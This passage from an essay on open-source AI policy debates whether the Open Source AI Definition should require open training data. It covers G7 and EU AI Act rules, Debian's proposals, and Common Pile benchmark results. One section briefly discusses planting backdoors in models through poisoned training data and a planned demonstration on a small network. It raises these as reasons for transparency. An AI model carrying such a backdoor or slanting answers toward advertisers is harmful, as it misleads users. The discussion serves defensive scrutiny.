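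If a model uses an openly licensed encyclopedia that anyone can download, the difference hardly matters, since a link to the right version gives people the data. It matters more if a company pays staff to write 50,000 questions and answers for training. The company owns the rights, the text contains no personal information, and nothing prevents publication, but the company wants to keep it from competitors. This data does not fit any of the four classes. The definition's wording would let the company withhold the data if it described it in enough detail for someone to build an equivalent system. The "all legally shareable data" rule would require the company to publish it.

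In 2025 the Open Source Initiative described its definition in the stricter way. Its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) listed complete training data as a requirement, with detailed information as the fallback "when distribution isn't possible". About a year after the OSAID's release, Maffulli, the Initiative's executive director at the time, gave the requirement in *Data is the key to Open Source AI* as "Full dataset (unless legally impossible)".

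A 2026 statement by the Open Source Initiative, however, suggests that the OSAID lets developers withhold training data they could share. On 29 May, ministers from the G7 group of large economies approved a non-binding vocabulary for AI openness, which the Initiative had helped to draft. Under it, a model in the "Open Source AI" category may omit training data only where sharing it is "legally or technically impossible", and its developer must then provide data information about the missing part. A higher category, "Open Source AI with Open Data", allows no exceptions. The Open Source Initiative (2026) said that the G7's criteria broadly followed the OSAID but restricted the exceptions to cases of impossibility. This comparison makes sense only if the OSAID has no such restriction, so the company with the 50,000 questions could probably withhold them and still comply. In August, the Open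 Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) referred only to sharing data and code "as prescribed by the OSAID", which does not resolve the ambiguity.

The Open Source Initiative also argues that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained on open data. So far, its own approach has not attracted the leading developers either. *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, by the software industry analyst firm RedMonk, sorted 40 prominent downloadable models into the G7's categories in mid-2026. Half had open licences, half had restrictive ones, and none qualified as "Open Source AI". RedMonk left out OLMo and Pythia, which it did not consider competitive. The borderline cases, from IBM, Meta and DeepSeek, all lacked the full training code. Copyright in training data and patients' privacy do not explain why a company withholds code, so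 legal obstacles to sharing data are not the only reason open-source AI is scarce.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act gives open-source developers a practical reason to care about the label, because it relaxes some duties for developers who release general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, under a free and open-source licence. To qualify, a developer must allow people to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and must publish its weights and information about its architecture and how to use it. The developer does not have to publish the training data or the training code.

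The European Commission (2025) explained its reading of these rules in July 2025, in *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A qualifying developer need not maintain technical documentation for regulators, supply documentation to companies that build on the model, or, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. The exemptions do not apply if the developer charges for access to the model or if the model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

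Open-source developers must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including by respecting opt-outs from data mining, and must publish a summary of their training content. The Commission's reason is that an open-source release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data. Developers of closed models must publish a summary too, so the Act treats disclosure about data as a duty of everyone who sells or releases a general-purpose model in the EU, not as part of what makes a model open.

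| | OSAID | G7 "Open Source AI" | EU open-source exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Required | Required | Required |
| Code to run the model | Required | Required | Not listed |
| Training code | Required | Required | Not listed |
| Training data | Detailed description | The data, or a description where sharing is impossible | Public summary, as for closed models |
| Limits on use | None | None | Proportionate safety limits allowed |

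The summary and the OSAID's data information have different purposes. The Act requires the summary to be "sufficiently detailed", but not detailed enough for someone to build an equivalent model. A developer could therefore qualify for the European exemption but fail the OSAID. It could also fail the Open Definition, because the Commission accepts narrow safety restrictions that the definition's "any purpose" rule forbids. The guidelines are not legally binding, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* notes, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

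The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to give developers of high-risk systems more time. It did not change Articles 53 and 54, which contain the open-source exemptions and the duty to publish a summary. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

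## The case for requiring open training data

Critics of the OSAID regard training data as a model's source code, or its closest equivalent. In their view, publishing weights with a description of the data is like publishing a working program with a description of its source code instead of the code itself.

### Data as source code

Alek Tarkowski and Paul Keller of the think tank Open Future conceded in *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) that data does not correspond exactly to source code. But they thought "open source" could apply to AI only by analogy, and that training data was the closest counterpart to source code.

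A Debian contributor went further in a message to the project's mailing list, *Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2025). The contributor argued that source code must let people see how software was built and audit it, as well as change it. Weights are enough for some changes, but they don't reveal which texts the developer chose or how people labelled them. If the contributor is right, the Open Source Initiative's point about fine-tuning is incomplete, because it barely addresses the freedom to study.

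Sam Johnston's essay *The Missing Third Leg*, posted on the Initiative's forum shortly before the OSAID came out, uses OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper as its example. OpenAI released Whisper's code and weights under the permissive MIT software licence but did not release the training recordings. According to Johnston, the company provided only a list of links to other organisations' datasets and one file of subtitles for a few dozen clips of a late-night talk show. He put the training audio at 800,000 hours, a figure that outsiders could not check. He argued that people can use and share Whisper but can't properly study it, or modify it beyond limited fine-tuning.

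Whisper is not a fair test of the finished OSAID. Johnston was criticising a draft. Version 1.0 requires the code for preparing the data and a full account of where the data came from, and the release he described lacked both.

An academic who replied to Johnston gave a better reason for wanting the data. Suppose a researcher changes Whisper's training code, trains on different recordings and gets fewer errors. The improvement may come from the new code or the new recordings. To find out which, she could also run the old code on the new recordings, but she would have to pay for a second training run and still couldn't check OpenAI's published results. The academic also worried that if the company behind a model closed, nobody else could rebuild the model to maintain it.

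Paris, Moon and Guo (2025), in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, likewise argue that code and weights do not secure the four freedoms without documentation and training data. They add that few organisations have the resources to develop a highly capable model. Most people would therefore search a published dataset rather than retrain a model on it. Searching takes far fewer resources and can reveal whether the training data included questions from a test later used to evaluate the model.

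### Tampering, and Debian's attempt at a rule

The Debian contributor was also worried about sabotage. Someone who controls a small part of the training data can plant a backdoor that makes the model respond in a chosen way to particular prompts. A company might have a financial motive to do something similar, such as training its model to praise its advertisers. Free software has always let developers include advertising, provided that other people may remove it. The contributor admitted that tampering would be hard to find in a huge dataset, but thought it would be far harder to find in the weights alone.

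This argument applies best to tampering that the developer doesn't know about. A dishonest developer could leave the poisoned examples out of the published dataset, and outsiders might have to retrain the model to notice.

Mo Zhou, a Debian developer, tried to make the critics' view a rule. His proposal, in Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), opened for discussion on 21 April. It would treat models released under a free licence without their original training data or training program as non-compliant with Debian's guidelines, from which both the Open Source Definition and the Open Definition descend. Debian could not include such models in "main", the core of its system. In an appendix, Debian acknowledged that some of these models might satisfy the OSAID. Aigars Mahinovs drafted a rival proposal, *Training data is not source code* (2025), which relied on the OSAID's idea of data information.

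Debian never voted on either. Zhou withdrew his proposal on 8 May, explaining in *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025) that the community was "underprepared". People had had too little time to write alternatives, and nobody knew which existing packages the rule would affect. He planned to use a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, to plant a backdoor in a small neural network. He would then test the claim that weights are the preferred form for making modifications by asking people how they would repair the network by editing its weights. Debian's vote of August 2026, recorded in its *General Resolution* (2026), was on a separate question, the use of language models in Debian's own work.

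In the mailing-list message, the contributor also answers Reda's copyright argument. They think it is probably fair to train a program to recognise cats on other people's photographs, whatever licence the photographs carry. But if nobody may redistribute the labelled photographs under free terms, the program has no source, and is therefore "a form of proprietary software". This is a good reply, because users still lack the data even if copyright law explains why the developer hasn't published it. It doesn't, however, address Reda's practical worry that a strict rule might exclude nearly every useful model.

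### What the label rewards

Tarkowski and Keller explain that people who work to open up data see open data as a goal in itself. These advocates see the OSAID as a form of openwashing because it signals that AI can be open when its data is not. Some also expect that a stricter rule would persuade developers to publish more data. Open Future thought this depended on whether there was much data that developers could share but didn't. The company could share its 50,000 privately written questions and answers, but the hospital could not share its confidential scans.

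Johnston complained that projects that publish everything would have to compete with secretive ones under the same label. Shuji Sado, who has long translated the Open Source Definition into Japanese, made a similar point in reply. Japan's National Institute of Informatics releases datasets and code, and Sado thought it unfair for models built on them to share a name with models whose developers disclose the minimum.

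Johnston thought that requiring open licences for data would be too restrictive. He wanted people to be able to obtain the data when they build the model. If the data later disappeared, the model would stop qualifying, just as a Linux distribution would if the server that held its source code failed. Defenders of the OSAID consider this result absurd in the case of Pythia and the Pile, but Johnston accepted it. Linux differs in one respect, however, because its licence allows anyone to put the source code on another server, and nobody had that permission for much of the Pile. Being able to download data today is therefore a weak basis for a lasting label, which is a reason to prefer open licences.

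### Three releases under the Open Definition

Version 2.1 of the Open Definition sets the stricter test. Suppose three developers each publish something as a free download in an open format.

The first developer publishes a plain-text corpus of public-domain books and CC BY articles. The corpus is open if it includes the article authors' names. Every text has an acceptable legal status, so the corpus passes clause 1.1, and a computer can easily process plain text. The developer is more likely to make a mistake over clause 1.2, which also requires any information that people need to comply with the licences. CC BY requires credit, so the authors' names must come with the articles. If the developer deletes the bylines to clean the text for training, the corpus fails clause 1.2.

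The second developer publishes a crawl of ten million web pages under ODC-By, the Open Data Commons attribution licence, but the pages remain under copyright. The licence covers the developer's rights in the collection and does not permit anyone to republish the pages. The crawl therefore fails clause 1.1, because most of its contents are neither in the public domain nor under an open licence. The developer could still publish the list of web addresses, with its own labels, as open data.

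Such crawls are common. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) notes that the large web datasets Dolma, FineWeb and TxT360 all use ODC-By. A participant in the discussion of Johnston's essay found the same licence on a mathematics dataset that ByteDance researchers built from 24 million web documents.

The third developer publishes a model's weights under the MIT licence, without the training data. Whether this release passes depends on what counts as the work, and version 2.1 does not settle whether that is the file or the whole system. Clause 2.2.5 does not help, because it only permits a licence to require the preferred form for making modifications, and the MIT licence doesn't require it.

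A licence that did require it might not help much either. Licence conditions bind the people who receive a work, not the rights holder who grants the licence. The developer could keep withholding the data, while users who passed on the weights might have to supply data they had never received. Lawyers would also have to decide whether the preferred form was the data or the weights, which is the question already in dispute. The Open Definition is therefore a much firmer basis for judging whether a dataset is open than whether a model is.

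### Training on open data alone

The Open Source Initiative predicted that requiring open data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. The prediction looked right in late 2024. Tarkowski and Keller thought there was too little open material, with too little variety, to train large models. In January 2025, *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* reported that nobody had yet trained a language model on open-access and public-domain data at a meaningful scale.

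Five months later, Kandpal and colleagues released the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, and Comma, a pair of language models trained on it. They accepted a licence only if it met version 2.1 of the Open Definition, so they left out material under non-commercial or no-derivatives licences. The project used the Open Definition directly in AI, rather than just sharing ancestry with it, although they note that several other standards rest on the same principle.

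The collection holds 7.6 terabytes from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court decisions, British parliamentary debates, Wikipedia and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. Computer code makes up almost two thirds of it by size. The main difficulty was "license laundering", where someone reposts a copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to give. Kandpal and colleagues therefore excluded sources whose licence information they didn't trust. For web text, they searched 52 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for pages with a Creative Commons mark. They then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept 537.

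Filtering and the removal of duplicates reduced the whole collection to 1.8 terabytes. To reach a training run of one trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words, the team repeated many of the sources six times. The second Comma model went through roughly the same mixture twice. Both have 7 billion parameters, and the team compared them with models of about the same size on eleven tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding:

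| Model | Training tokens | Only open text? | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma v0.1-1T | 1 trillion | Yes | 54.7 |
| OpenLLaMA | 1 trillion | No | 54.5 |
| MPT | 1 trillion | No | 54.3 |
| StableLM | 1 trillion | No | 54.0 |
| Llama 1 | 1 trillion | No | 53.4 |
| RPJ-INCITE | 1 trillion | No | 48.6 |
| DeepSeekLLM | 2 trillion | No | 58.8 |
| Comma v0.1-2T | 2 trillion | Yes | 57.4 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | No | 55.8 |
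| OLMo Twin | 2 trillion | No | 51.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | No | 71.3 |

Comma's narrow lead among the one-trillion-token models comes from coding. On the nine tests that don't involve code, it averaged 58.9, about a point below four of its five rivals. It was weakest on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, where it scored 62.6 and the others between 70 and 78. The Common Pile has few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sport, which seem to help with that test.

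In a smaller experiment to isolate the effect of the data, the team trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models, each on 28 billion tokens from a different dataset. The model trained on the Common Pile averaged 40.8, while the best of the models trained on three earlier collections that aimed to be open averaged 37.6. The model trained on FineWeb, the ODC-By web crawl, averaged 43.7, so the licence rule lowered the score by about three points at that scale.

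The difference from Qwen3 is much larger, but Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 times as much text as the first Comma model, so the licences are not the only cause. Quantity is still a problem for open data. The team had already repeated some sources up to 16 times for the second model, and expected diminishing returns. The supply is growing, with about half of the Common Pile dating from 2020 or later, but the collection is mainly English. Qwen3 8B was a small model from spring 2025, and the best open-weight models of late 2026 are far stronger.

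The prediction of a niche has held for the leading models, but it was wrong if it meant that open data could not produce a useful model. Comma roughly matches models that well-funded companies released in 2023, given the same amount of training. Its training dataset, the Common Pile, would fit on one large hard drive, although the Debian contributor thought the best argument against requiring data was that there is too much of it to store.

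Systems such as OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, fall between Comma and ordinary open-weight models. The institute publishes OLMo's training data, so people can search it and train on it, but the data includes copyrighted web pages. OLMo would satisfy Johnston but not someone who wants the data to meet the Open Definition.

Open licences also leave the problem of credit unsolved. Kandpal and colleagues can list the authors in their dataset, but no one yet has a reliable way to tell which of them influenced a particular answer from the model.

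### Possible compromises

One solution is to grade models. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework has three classes, called Open Model, Open Tooling and Open Science. All three require documentation of the data, but only Open Science, the most complete, requires the datasets. *Data Governance in Open Source AI* (Tarkowski, 2025), the white paper from the Paris workshop, reports the critics' objection that grading makes openwashing easier. Google's Gemma, for example, might qualify for a lower class although Google hasn't shared its training data. The Open Source Initiative preferred a single line between open and not open. The G7's vocabulary has since moved towards grades, with a separate category for AI with open data.

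Another solution is to give systems without open data a different name. Johnston suggested "Open Source AI Lite" or "Lesser Open Source AI", after the Lesser GPL, a software licence that makes concessions to proprietary programs. In *Training data access*, another discussion on the Initiative's forum, an Italian participant argued that a different standard "really deserves a different name", because legislators trust the Initiative to keep the meaning of "open source" stable.

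Tarkowski and Keller wanted to reserve "open source" for systems with open data, and thought the OSAID's requirements matched what many people call "open weights". But the OSAID requires training code and data information, which most open-weight releases lack. A third name would be more accurate than "open source" or "open weights" for systems that meet the OSAID without open data.

The white paper puts less emphasis on labels. It proposes "data commons", in which communities or trusted institutions decide who may use data that they cannot or will not make fully open. This might suit the community whose speech recordings a foreign company wants, but a strict open-data rule would exclude any model trained on those recordings. Tarkowski also recognises that if communities restrict such data to stop powerful companies from exploiting it, there may be less open-source AI for everyone, including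 those communities.

The Digital Public Goods Alliance keeps a register of open technology that serves the UN's development goals, and has had to decide which AI systems qualify. In 2024 its expert group followed the Open Source Initiative's draft, and the Alliance's *Community of Practice Recommendations for Assessing AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* did not strictly require developers to open the complete training dataset. The Alliance's secretariat leaned towards requiring it. The secretariat had recently begun to require fully open licences for datasets on the register, and did not want to undermine open data by treating AI more leniently. The Alliance's paper *The Role of Open Data in AI systems as Digital Public Goods* accepted that a strict requirement might mean fewer AI systems on the register.

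The Digital Public Goods Alliance began taking applications for AI systems in May 2025, according to its chief technology officer, Ricardo Mirón Torres. Its standard contains an open-data clause, but in June the Alliance was reviewing how that clause should apply to AI, using the United Nations University's report as one source (Digital Public Goods Alliance, 2026). A strict rule is easier to defend for the Alliance's register than for the OSAID, because a model left off the register can still be called open source.
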